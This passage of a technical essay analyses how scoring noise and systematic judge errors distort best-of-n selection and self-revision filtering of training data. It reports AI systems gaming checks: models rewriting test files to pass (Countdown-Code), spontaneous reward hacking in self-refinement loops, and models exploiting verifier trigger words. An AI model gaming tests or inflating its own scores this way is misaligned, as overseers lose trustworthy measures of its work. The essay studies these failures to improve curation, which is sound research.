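At n = 4, the regressional loss is six times the extremal loss if h is 0.5, but only one and a half times if h is 0.8. With the more reliable scorer, the extremal loss overtakes the regressional loss at about n = 11. The correlations of the five judges that Landesberg compared correspond to an h of 0.05 to 0.49. For judges like these, the regressional loss would be larger up to the turning point.

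The comparison changes if the curator cares more about regret, the shortfall against perfect selection, than about the accuracy of the winning score. A perfect scorer would gain ad/√h, so the regret due to noise is ad(1/√h − 1). When h is 0.5, this regret is 0.41ad, less than half of the regressional loss in the table. The extremal loss overtakes the regret at 83 percent of the turning point, or an n of about 150 for the invented scorer. A curator who only wants good training examples should therefore worry about the extremal effect at a smaller n than one who reports the winning scores as a measure of quality.

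Adding noise to a scorer can delay the turning point, but noise doesn't create it. Suppose the scorer that rewards length also makes independent normal errors, with the same variance as the part of its score that depends on length. Selection then favors long revisions less strongly, so the best n moves from just over 30 to about 300. The winners are worse at small n, though, and at n = 16 their average quality falls from 7.16 to 6.95. Noise can therefore cause most of the overstatement while the extremal effect determines the best n.

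The split assumes that the score rises in a straight line with d, but Gao and colleagues reported that a straight line fitted their data poorly. The best-of-n scores were slightly concave in d, meaning that they rose a little more slowly as selection became stricter. Normally distributed scores would follow nearly a straight line, with a slight bend in the other direction, because their ratio of selection strength to d rises only from 1.28 at n = 2 to 1.33 at n = 1,000. The difference may arise because very high scores were rarer than under a normal distribution. The crossover is therefore a rough estimate. The turning point is more reliable because it comes from the gold scores alone.

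The law also implies that choosing an n moderately far from the optimum loses little of the true gain. The true gain at d, as a share of the gain at the turning point D, is 1 − (1 − d/D)². If the turning point is at n = 64, best-of-16 already achieves 94 percent of the maximum. If it is at n = 16, best-of-64 still achieves 90 percent. But if the turning point is at n = 4, best-of-64 gives worse answers than choosing at random.

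### Why some scorers fail early

The turning point varies widely across studies with other scorers. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) used human judgments instead of a gold scorer. When summaries were selected by ROUGE, a formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked at a smaller n and a lower level than when they were selected by a trained reward model. For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning.

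In summarization, OpenAI could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality fell. That figure may not apply to best-of-n, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same change in quality, and that gold scores under reinforcement learning follow a different law, R = d(a − b log d).

Khalaf and colleagues used much weaker scorers, with 44 million parameters, and a larger reward model as the gold scorer. They trained the scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels randomly wrong, and selected among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As n grew, quality rose and then fell in some runs, fell from the start in others, and in others stayed flat or fell before rising at large n. The rise and fall was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training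 data.

Random errors in the score can't cause a decline, but random labeling mistakes make one worse because training turns them into systematic errors in the score. A scorer trained on wrong labels learns wrong associations and applies them in the same way to every answer with the relevant feature.

The difficulty of the problems matters as well as the scorer's strength. In the grade-school math experiment by Yu and colleagues, accuracy at n = 512 was about a tenth below its peak. With the same reward model, accuracy fell from 11.5 to 8.5 percent on harder competition math and from 17.3 to 1.7 percent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With two small scorers from 2025, accuracy on the grade-school problems also rose and then fell, and both did worse than the older reward model.

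Stronger scorers often show no clear decline within the range tested. Gui and colleagues measured the results below with reward models that saw both the question and the answer. MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, and MBPP+ is the test of short programs on which some reward models did worse than chance.

| Reward model | Task | Largest n | Best n | Accuracy lost from best to largest n |
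|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 256 | 256 | None |
| Tulu, 8 billion | MATH-500 | 256 | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Eurus, 7 billion | MBPP+ | 32 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | MBPP+ | 32 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling, 7 billion | MBPP+ | 32 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2, 7 billion | MBPP+ | 32 | 1 | 17.1 points |

A best n of 1 means that selecting by score never helped. This happened even with a scorer of 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent it, despite the trend Gao and colleagues found within one family of models. Gui and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the pairing of generator and scorer, but they could not trace it to a particular feature of the programs.

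The percentile curve explains much of this variety. If quality falls only in the top 1 percent, a test up to n = 16 will probably show steady improvement, and the decline will appear closer to n = 100 or later. If quality falls across the top half, best-of-4 may already be worse than best-of-2. Khalaf and colleagues tested an intermediate case by reversing a scorer's ranking of the top 5 percent of 60,000 summaries. When n was about 50 or more, a rule that sometimes picks a lower-scored summary achieved about 10 percent more true quality than best-of-n.

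The softer rule helps less when a scorer has several kinds of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, where the top-scored actions became more overrated as n grew. With 75 candidate actions, no single degree of softness was best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the improvement was modest.

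Averaging over prompts can hide failures that begin at small n. If quality peaks at a small n for easy questions and a large n for hard ones, the average may keep rising while more samples worsen the answers to easy questions.

Rare defects have little effect at the settings that data curators report. Answers with the top 1 percent of scores make up at most 4 percent of what a top-quarter filter keeps and about 8 percent of best-of-8 winners. Even if the scorer misjudged all of them, noise would usually account for more of the gap between score and quality. The extremal effect can still dominate if the scorer has very little noise on ordinary answers, or if its errors affect a large part of the pool, as the results on MBPP+ suggest.

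## What "tails come apart" predicts for filtered self-revisions

Random error inflates the winning score and also makes the winner unlikely to be the best revision in its batch. Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* (2014) explains why, and its argument leads to predictions to check against experiments on models that revise their own answers.

### Why the top-scored item is seldom the best

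Height helps in basketball, where the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but the best players aren't the tallest. Similarly, the fastest serves on record don't belong to the best tennis players of their time. On a scatter plot, two correlated quantities form a roughly elliptical cloud. The end of an ellipse is rounded, so the point farthest to the right is usually not the highest.

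Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3.0. Adding the two scores gives 5.5 for the first person and 6.0 for the second, so the richest person probably comes from the larger group. The average member of the smaller group is still richer, but the larger group has more chances to include someone exceptionally conscientious.

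For revisions, the score corresponds to intelligence, and everything about quality that the score doesn't predict corresponds to conscientiousness. Many revisions score just below the top one, so at least one of them is more likely than the top-scored revision to be exceptional in those other respects.

In the essay's geometric version of the argument, Lewis represents the two quantities as arrows and mistakenly takes the cosine of the angle between them to be r² instead of r. With an r² of 0.5, he predicts that someone 4 standard deviations above average on one quantity will be 2 above average on the other. The prediction should be 4 × 0.71 = 2.8, a level about ten times rarer. The shrinkage formula does multiply by r², but it applies to score and quality measured in the same points. When each quantity is measured in its own standard deviations, the multiplier is r.

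Lewis claims that some other item is probably better than the top-scored one. This differs from regression to the mean, where the top-scored item is worse than its score indicates. Shrinking the scores corrects that overstatement but doesn't make the top-scored item any more likely to be the best.

With an h of 0.5, half of the winner's score gain is real whether the batch contains two revisions or 100, but the chance that the winner is truly the best falls from 75 percent with two revisions to about 23 percent with 100. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a 50 percent chance of picking the best item requires an r of about 0.83 with 16 items and 0.91 with 100.

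*Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026) notes that the same item can rank highest on two measures if a shared cause drives both. For example, if only one revision catches a dangerous drug interaction, it may be far ahead of the others in both quality and score.

### Choosing among 100 revisions

Suppose a model writes 100 revisions of the ibuprofen answer and the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. The highest-quality revision has an expected quality 2.51 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 for the top-scored revision. The highest-quality revision's expected score is also 1.77 standard deviations above average, which would usually rank about fifth.

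The curator doesn't know which of the lower-scored revisions is best, so the top-scored one remains the best choice. The second-highest scorer has an expected quality of only 1.52. Lewis reaches the same conclusion about charities, where the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, although some other charity is probably better. He adds that spreading money over several may sometimes make sense. A curator could similarly have the pharmacist mark the five top-scored revisions and keep the best of them, which would raise expected quality to about 2.3.

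### A regressional or an extremal effect

People disagree about which type of Goodhart's law the "tails come apart" argument falls under. Its focus on extremes suggests the extremal effect. Two quantities that are closely correlated in most of the population seem to be less closely related among the highest values. For imperfectly correlated normal variables, the highest values even become independent as the number of items grows without limit.

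Lewis also considers a clearly extremal explanation, which he calls "too much of a good thing". Great height might make a basketball player less agile. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common, but that it would be strange if they explained every case.

His general explanation doesn't require a trade-off, which is the main reason to call the effect regressional. It applies even when score and quality are jointly normal. In that case, stricter selection may miss the best item but doesn't lower average quality.

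*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) takes a third position, that the regressional effect isn't an example of Goodhart's law. It argues that a measure that was imperfect to begin with is no worse at the top, and that the statistical regularity doesn't collapse. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond those expected from the imperfect correlation. David Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already clarified the connection with Lewis's argument.

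The objection is somewhat persuasive as a reading of Goodhart's original sentence. But for a curator, it is more useful to distinguish problems that call for discounting the winning score from problems that call for a looser filter. Lewis's general argument gives no reason to loosen the filter, so it belongs with the regressional effect.

### The reliability of a measured improvement

Many filters, including the one in *R2-Write*, compare a revision with its draft rather than with other revisions. These filters have to measure how much the revision improves on the draft, which is harder than measuring the quality of either.

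Let the subscript 0 stand for the draft and 1 for the revision. The measured gain is

S₁ − S₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (X₁ − X₀).

If both errors have variance σ_X² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of X₁ − X₀ is 2σ_X²(1 − ρ). If the true gain is also independent of the change in error,

reliability of the gain = Var(V₁ − V₀) / [Var(V₁ − V₀) + 2σ_X²(1 − ρ)].

Suppose quality and error each have variance 1, so that a single score has a reliability of 0.5. A revision usually resembles its draft, so true gains vary less than quality does. Let their variance be 0.25, which implies a correlation of 0.875 between draft quality and revision quality. If the errors in the two scores have a correlation ρ of 0.5, the error in the measured gain has variance 1, and the reliability of the gain is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. True gains therefore account for only a fifth of the variance in measured gains, compared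 with the half of score variance that quality accounts for.

Errors that the two versions share make the measured gain more reliable. If the judge overrates a confident tone and both versions have it, the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Raising ρ, the correlation between the two versions' errors, to 0.9 increases the reliability of the gain to 0.56, and lowering ρ to 0 reduces it to 0.11.

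Random error can also produce an apparent gain when a pipeline revises only low-scored drafts. Some drafts score low through bad luck, and these tend to score higher when the judge scores them again. In the example, if the pipeline revises every draft that scores below average and the revisions are no better than the drafts, the revisions will still score an average of 0.28 points higher.

This complicates the results of *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects. The agents review their own work and revise it when the score is below a threshold. Revision raised Claude Code's and Kimi Code's scores for research ideas and experiments by an average of 2 to 3 points, but tended to leave their scores for written papers unchanged or lower them. A rebound from unluckily low first scores may explain part of the gains, but probably not all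 of them.

High-scored drafts should show the opposite pattern. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic chat models, reports that when a model revised answers it had rated 4 or 5 out of 5, the score sometimes dropped to 3. It attributes the drops to excessive revision that made the answers less coherent or empathetic. But some of those answers probably got their 4 or 5 by luck, and might have scored lower on a second rating even without changes. Rescoring unchanged drafts would show how much of the rise or fall comes from luck.

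### When the reviser writes for the critic

The formula assumes that scoring errors favor revisions no more than drafts, which is doubtful when the reviser has read the scorer's criticisms. In *CuratorKIT*, the targeted rewrite addresses the answer's lowest-scoring dimension, using the judge's note about the weakness. The rewrite may fix the weakness, or only add the kind of sentence that the judge scores highly.

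Let b be the average amount by which writing for the critic raises the score without raising quality. The measured gain is then the sum of the true gain, b and random error. If b is the same for every revision, b cancels when the filter compares revisions with each other, but not when it compares them with the draft.

The table applies a filter that accepts every revision scoring above its draft, with a gain reliability of 0.2 as before.

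| Average true gain, all revisions | b | Share accepted | Measured gain, accepted revisions | True gain, accepted revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 41% | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 59% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

If revising makes answers slightly worse on average, the accepted revisions can also be worse than their drafts, even though they all look like improvements. The same difficulty arose in Hu and Tang's loops after the first rewrite.

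### What the argument predicts

If random, independent error is the only problem, the measured gain should shrink when a second scorer with its own independent errors rescores the selected revisions. With an h of 0.5, the gain on the second scorer should be half the gain on the first.

Qualities that the scorer doesn't measure should be about average among the winners, or below average if they correlate negatively with the score. Suppose the scorer doesn't measure brevity, but longer revisions tend to score higher, so that brevity has a correlation of −0.3 with the score. Best-of-16 winners will then be about half a standard deviation less brief than the average revision.

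A curator should look for such trade-offs in the whole pool, because selection can make one appear where none exists. A comment on the forum version of *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of math and verbal SAT scores, which can be negatively correlated within a school because its students have similar totals. If a revision's score is the sum of two independent qualities with equal variance, their correlation is zero in the pool but −0.71 among the top tenth.

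Scorers that agree about ordinary revisions should often disagree about which revision is best. If two scorers have independent errors and each correlates at 0.71 with quality, they correlate at 0.5 with each other. They rank two random revisions in the same order two thirds of the time, but give the same revision out of 100 the top score only about one time in ten.

Scorers can disagree in this way even when neither is wrong. Honesty about risks and consideration for an anxious reader, for example, may favor the same ordinary revisions, because a careless answer violates both principles. They can diverge at the top, where the most candid revision lists every rare side effect and so isn't the most considerate. The curator has to decide how much each principle counts toward V before more accurate scoring can settle which revision is better.

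As selection becomes stricter, average quality should rise more slowly than scores, but it shouldn't fall. If it does, something other than independent normal error is causing it. In a chain of revisions, the reviser may be making the text worse.

### Essays that a model edits and grades

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the same model revises and scores text. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback, and a second copy edited the essay in response. They ran this cycle five times.

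The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. Three human graders scored each version using the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same chain of edits. Another copy of the model also scored every version without seeing the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After editing, the judge's scores were much higher than the human scores, while the separate copy's scores stayed close to the human ones. The gains shrank on fresh scoring, as predicted, but lucky selection can't be the reason, because every edit replaced the previous version regardless of its score. A systematic term like b explains the inflation better.

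Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author share the same weaknesses because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the separate copy was also the same model and its scores matched the human ones. It also mattered whether the judge and author had seen the same number of earlier rounds. When both saw one round, or both saw three, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was not statistically significant.

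Scores from the judge and the human graders both kept improving only for conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. Human scores for depth, details and style leveled off after the first round or fell in the last few. Conventions are easier to check than depth, so the reviewer had fewer ways to raise the judge's scores without improving the essay.

GPT-3.5's overall human scores fell in the last round. Random error in the judge's scores can't explain this, because nobody selected essays by those scores. The later edits probably made the essays worse, although the size of the drop is uncertain with only 23 original essays. The judge's scores for GPT-4 were also inflated, but less, and its human scores rose in the later rounds.

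### What Constitutional AI's revisions gained and lost

Bai and colleagues checked successive revisions with scores from separate preference models trained only on human feedback, so a weakness shared by the reviser and the scorer was less likely to inflate the scores. One preference model was trained on comparisons of harmlessness, another on comparisons of helpfulness, and a third on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with each revision, but the helpfulness scores fell.

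The fall in helpfulness is consistent with the prediction about qualities that conflict with the target, since all 16 principles concerned harm. Part of the fall was intended, because the prompts asked for harmful things and a good revision had to withhold some of what the user wanted.

The first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. Later revisions sometimes helped further, but the improvement was less obvious when Bai and colleagues read the answers, even though the scores kept rising. This is consistent with scores rising faster than quality, but an informal reading can't establish it.

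The critiques seem to have contributed little in large models. Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and that revisions written without one scored almost as well. Using more principles made the revisions more diverse but didn't raise their harmlessness scores.

In later versions of the procedure, the results depended heavily on which model did the revising. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), self-revision greatly reduced harm in models based on Llama but helped much less in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which often failed to detect the harm in their own drafts. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) found repeated emojis in many of Llama 3-8B's final revisions. Principles about harm don't call for removing emojis, and the model fine-tuned on these revisions imitated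 the repetition by repeating whole sentences.

*Statutory AI* (2026), which replaces the general principles with legal norms, used two judge models to score the revisions. By both judges' scores, revision made models much less vulnerable to harmful requests, but the size of the improvement differed. In one comparison, one judge rated 70.5 percent of the answers revised under ordinary constitutional principles as safe, and the other rated 57.2 percent as safe. These are averages over all the answers, so they don't show whether both judges would give the same revision the highest score.

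### Whether the average revision is an improvement

The results in the table of accepted revisions depend heavily on the average true gain. Several recent studies measured this gain against answer keys or fixed checklists, and most found it close to zero or negative when the model received no outside help.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, math and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against the problem's fixed checklist of about ten items. Proprietary reasoning models' scores changed by −0.8 to +2.6 percentage points over five rounds of self-revision. The models had plenty of room to improve, since Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 31.3 percent and GPT-5 at 29.1 percent.

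When the models received the checklist items they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90 percent by the fifth round. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 percent, a gain of 79.7 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to find them. The result also shows how high a score can rise when the reviser knows the criteria. The checklist can't measure whether the revisions got worse in ways it doesn't cover.

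*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how well models and people revise their own answers. People improved on all three tasks, by an average of 17.8 percent when estimating ratings from film reviews and by 6.0 and 4.7 percent on two reasoning tasks. Every model got worse at estimating film ratings, by between 5.1 and 29.2 percent, and changed little on the two reasoning tasks. Further tests with the GPT-5 series gave similar results.

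The wording of the revision request also affects accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral one. When instructions pushed harder for a change, the models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

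These studies mostly look at answers that are either right or wrong, and many of the models are no longer the strongest available. Removing harm from a deliberately harmful draft is an easier task, because the draft has an obvious fault and the instruction specifies it. A curator therefore can't assume the large gains in harmlessness will carry over to ordinary answers.

### A loop that filters its own revisions

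*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao et al., 2025) describes a pipeline similar to the filter in the table. One model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, criticizes an answer, rewrites it and then judges whether the rewrite is better. If it picks the rewrite, the cycle repeats, up to ten times. Otherwise the loop stops and keeps the previous version for fine-tuning.

To check the judge's consistency, Cayir and colleagues showed it each pair of successive versions ten more times in random order. The judge always preferred the first revision to the original answer, but its agreement with its earlier verdicts dropped to 80 percent within four revisions. When it compared the last accepted version with the rejected one that followed, agreement was near 50 percent, about what chance would produce.

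One would expect this pattern if true gains shrink with each revision while the error stays the same size. It also means that the loop stops partly by chance. If further revisions are no better and the judge accepts each with probability one half, the loop will accept one unnecessary revision on average before it stops. That does little harm if the revisions are equally good, but Cayir and colleagues found that answers became more verbose when revision continued without a judge.

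The gains were smaller under other judges than under the pipeline's own judge, Llama 3.3-70B. Cayir and colleagues compared Llama 3.1-8B fine-tuned on the refined data with the same model fine-tuned on the original data. Llama 3.3-70B preferred the refined-data model 69.3 percent of the time, while GPT-4, Claude and Gemini preferred it 61.6 to 64.2 percent of the time. Their margins above 50 percent, the rate that would mean no difference, were 60 to 74 percent as large as Llama 3.3-70B's. For a larger fine-tuned model, they were 84 to 95 percent as large. The difference is in the predicted direction, but Llama 3.3-70B may also favor answers that resemble its own.

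On a task with checkable answers, finding an acronym for a title, the self-revision loop raised accuracy from 74.8 percent for single attempts to 81.2 percent. On three open-ended datasets, GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers to single attempts 85 to 89 percent of the time. Win rates and accuracy aren't comparable, since a small but consistent improvement can win most comparisons. The accuracy figure is better evidence of a true gain because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

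*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a judge without a reference answer accepted 72 percent of wrong answers in self-play experiments, where a model trains on its own output. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only about 1 percent.

Models do not always favor their own work, however. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models were less willing to accept a correct fix to their own draft than a model that hadn't written it. A program had verified each fix, and the study found little or no such reluctance. Earlier studies that it cites found clearer bias when models judged the quality of free-form text, including during self-revision. The systematic term is therefore probably largest where a curator has no program to check the answer and depends most on the judge.

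## Setting the filter when the selected outputs become training data

Fine-tuning uses the text of the selected answers but not their scores, so an inflated score does harm only when it lets a worse answer into the training set. The harm depends on what these worse answers have in common.

### What a model learns from a scorer's mistakes

Fine-tuning makes the answers in the training set more probable. If it worked perfectly, the model would produce each type of answer as often as that type appears in the set.

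Suppose a curator uses best-of-16 to select training drafts for thousands of medical questions. One draft wins because the judge's score happened to be high on that run, another because of an unusual turn of phrase. These drafts share no feature that would shift the model in one direction, so their effects largely cancel. The noise makes the selected drafts worse than those a perfect scorer would have picked, but the training set is still better than the pool of drafts.

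A repeated mistake accumulates instead. In the earlier flattery example, flattering revisions made up 1 percent of the pool but about 13 percent of best-of-16 winners. A model that reproduced its training set exactly would flatter the user at that same rate.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends on nothing about the prompt or the answer except whether the answer is correct, and systematic otherwise. By this definition, a judge's consistent preference for a confident tone is systematic even if tone is unrelated to quality. The shrinkage formula treats that preference as noise, which is correct for predicting the winners' quality. But if tone has a correlation of 0.4 with the score, best-of-16 winners will sound 0.7 standard deviations more confident than the average revision, and a model trained on them will learn to sound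 more confident too.

Even random mistakes in the training data can carry over into a model's answers. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and 30 percent of the training examples give one of the ten at random while the rest give the correct one. The correct answer then makes up 73 percent of the examples and each wrong one 3 percent, so a model that reproduces these shares is wrong 27 percent of the time. Sampling at a lower temperature favors the more probable answers. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the model is correct 98.5 percent of the time. If all the wrong examples gave the same wrong answer, it would be correct only 88 percent of the time.

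*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on one partly random expert of this kind can outperform the expert at a low enough temperature. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) reports that the method works with several experts as long as their errors are uncorrelated. A mistake that appears in most of the examples for a question becomes more frequent at low temperature.

### Experiments with noisy labels and rewards

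*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested how well random errors average out by fine-tuning three older models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with a random share of the training labels flipped. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
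| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

When 40 percent of labels are wrong, most are still correct, so a model that averaged out the errors perfectly would lose no accuracy. The models lost at most four points with 20 percent of labels wrong, but with 40 percent wrong, one of them did little better than guessing.

Real labeling errors tend to do more damage than simulated ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that on NoiseBench, which tests how well models can be trained to recognize names in text, errors made by experts, crowd workers and language models were considerably harder to cope with than random ones.

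Reinforcement learning allows a more direct comparison of random and systematic errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a verifier that makes random mistakes and finds that they mainly slow learning down, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Egashira and colleagues found much the same when they used a verifier with random errors to train models to add and subtract decimals.

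They then made the verifier accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code and state an arbitrary result. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct verifier.

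The review also includes exceptions in both directions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 percent on a math test when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were wrong, compared with 76 percent without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were wrong. Some systematic errors did almost no harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a widely used set of programming tests that accept some wrong programs. These leaks inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, probably because each leak was specific to one task, so the model did not learn a general way to exploit the tests.

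These results probably overstate the danger for a curator who filters once. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds a trick by chance produces it more often and receives more reward for it at every step. A single round of best-of-16 can make a trick at most 16 times as common.

### Small datasets, many epochs and repeated rounds

Chance variation averages out only over many examples. Suppose 10 percent of revisions end with a question, regardless of score. Among 50 selected revisions, the share that end with a question has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so 18 percent would not be surprising, and the model would learn a habit that nobody selected for. Among 5,000, the standard error is 0.4 points.

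Training for many epochs, or passes through the data, can also make the model memorize outputs that scored well by luck. Research reviewed in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that networks learn the consistent patterns in their data first and memorize the wrong labels later. Stopping early therefore limits memorization, as does training only a small set of added weights, which leaves less capacity for it.

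Repeated rounds mainly make systematic errors worse. If the model that flatters in 13 percent of its answers generates the next pool, and the judge scores each type as before, about 85 percent of the next best-of-16 winners will be flattering. Average quality will then be lower than in the original pool, because a flattering answer should score only 5. Each round can multiply a rare type's share by up to 16, so two rounds can multiply it by up to 256.

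The scorer may also become less accurate as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one. By the third round, the scorer may therefore be much less accurate than it was when measured before the first.

### The cost in quantity and variety

A strict filter also leaves fewer examples, and they may be less varied. This cost would exist even if the scorer were perfect.

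*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) measured both the correctness of filtered data and the performance of the model trained on it. The method needs no known solutions. A model writes 15 programs for each of 19,764 programming problems, and the method runs them on test inputs and groups those that give identical outputs. If the programs fall into many groups, the model is probably unsure how to solve the problem. The filter drops problems on which all programs agree, and problems on which disagreement, measured as entropy scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold. For each remaining problem, the program whose outputs agree most with the others becomes the preferred answer and is paired with up to three rejected ones.

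With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the threshold ranged from 1.0, the most lenient, to 0.1. As the filter tightened, the share of pairs with a correct preferred program and an incorrect rejected one rose from about 15 percent to over 60 percent. The trained model improved as the threshold fell to 0.3 and got worse below that, although the data kept getting more accurate. Zhang, Cheng and Hu attribute the decline to smaller and less diverse training data, since the number of correct pairs fell even as their share rose.

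A fall in the trained model's performance is therefore not by itself evidence of a Goodhart effect. If stricter selection had favored overrated answers, the share of correct pairs should have fallen too. The smaller amount of data is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because a stricter threshold also changes which problems remain. A curator could test this by training a model on a random subset of the 0.3 data, equal in size to the 0.1 data. If that model did as badly as the one trained on the 0.1 data, the number of examples would be enough to explain the decline.

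Filtering was still worthwhile. The model's average score on four benchmarks started at 61.6 percent. Without filtering, fine-tuning on the preferred programs lowered it to 57.9 percent, and preference training on all 46,734 pairs lowered it to 60.1 percent. The full method, which filters the pairs and gives less weight to those with little agreement, raised it to 63.3 percent with 6,372 pairs.

A curator who tightens the filter from the top quarter of a pool to the top twentieth can keep the same number of examples by generating five times as many outputs. Variety is harder to restore, especially if one threshold applies to all prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with scores averaging 7, and half are hard, with scores averaging 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A filter that keeps the top tenth of the pool takes only about 1 percent of its answers from the hard prompts. Generating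 more answers doesn't change that share, but keeping the best of ten answers to each prompt raises it to half.

Selecting within each prompt also avoids comparing scores across prompts, which may not be comparable. Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt for their synthetic test for this reason. But hard prompts then contribute more mistakes to the training data. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If half the answers to a prompt are correct, 95 percent of the accepted ones are correct, but if only 2 percent are correct, that share falls to 27 percent. A sensible compromise is to select within each prompt but drop prompts on which very few answers pass, or whose best answer falls below a minimum score.

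### Cheats that pass the test

If a verifier only passes or fails answers, raising the threshold can't remove a program that exploits a flaw in the test, because it gets the same top score of 1 as a program that solves the task. Generating more answers and keeping the best only adds more answers tied at 1.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of using such cheats as training data. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, so it can pass by rewriting the test to accept anything. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the training examples and sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it found no solution. A filter kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the test, of which about 1.2 percent, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

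After five epochs of fine-tuning on these attempts, the models hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning with the same test then raised cheating rates to peaks of 80 to 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct copied the teacher's method of overriding the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the target number.

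Three smaller models trained on 2,000 examples each started cheating earlier when cheats made up 10 or 20 percent of the data than when they made up 5 percent. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried.

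The experiment shows that testing a model right after fine-tuning can miss a flaw that later training amplifies, so a curator whose model will go on to reinforcement learning should look for cheats in the data as well as in the model's answers. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning alone turns a 1 percent flaw into a serious one.

Since the threshold is fixed, a second check has to examine something else. In *Countdown-Code*, comparing the files before and after each attempt would catch every cheat, because cheating requires editing the test or the problem. Less visible cheating needs a subtler check. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) hid the correct answers to math and programming problems in the prompts, so that a model could copy an answer and write plausible reasoning around it.

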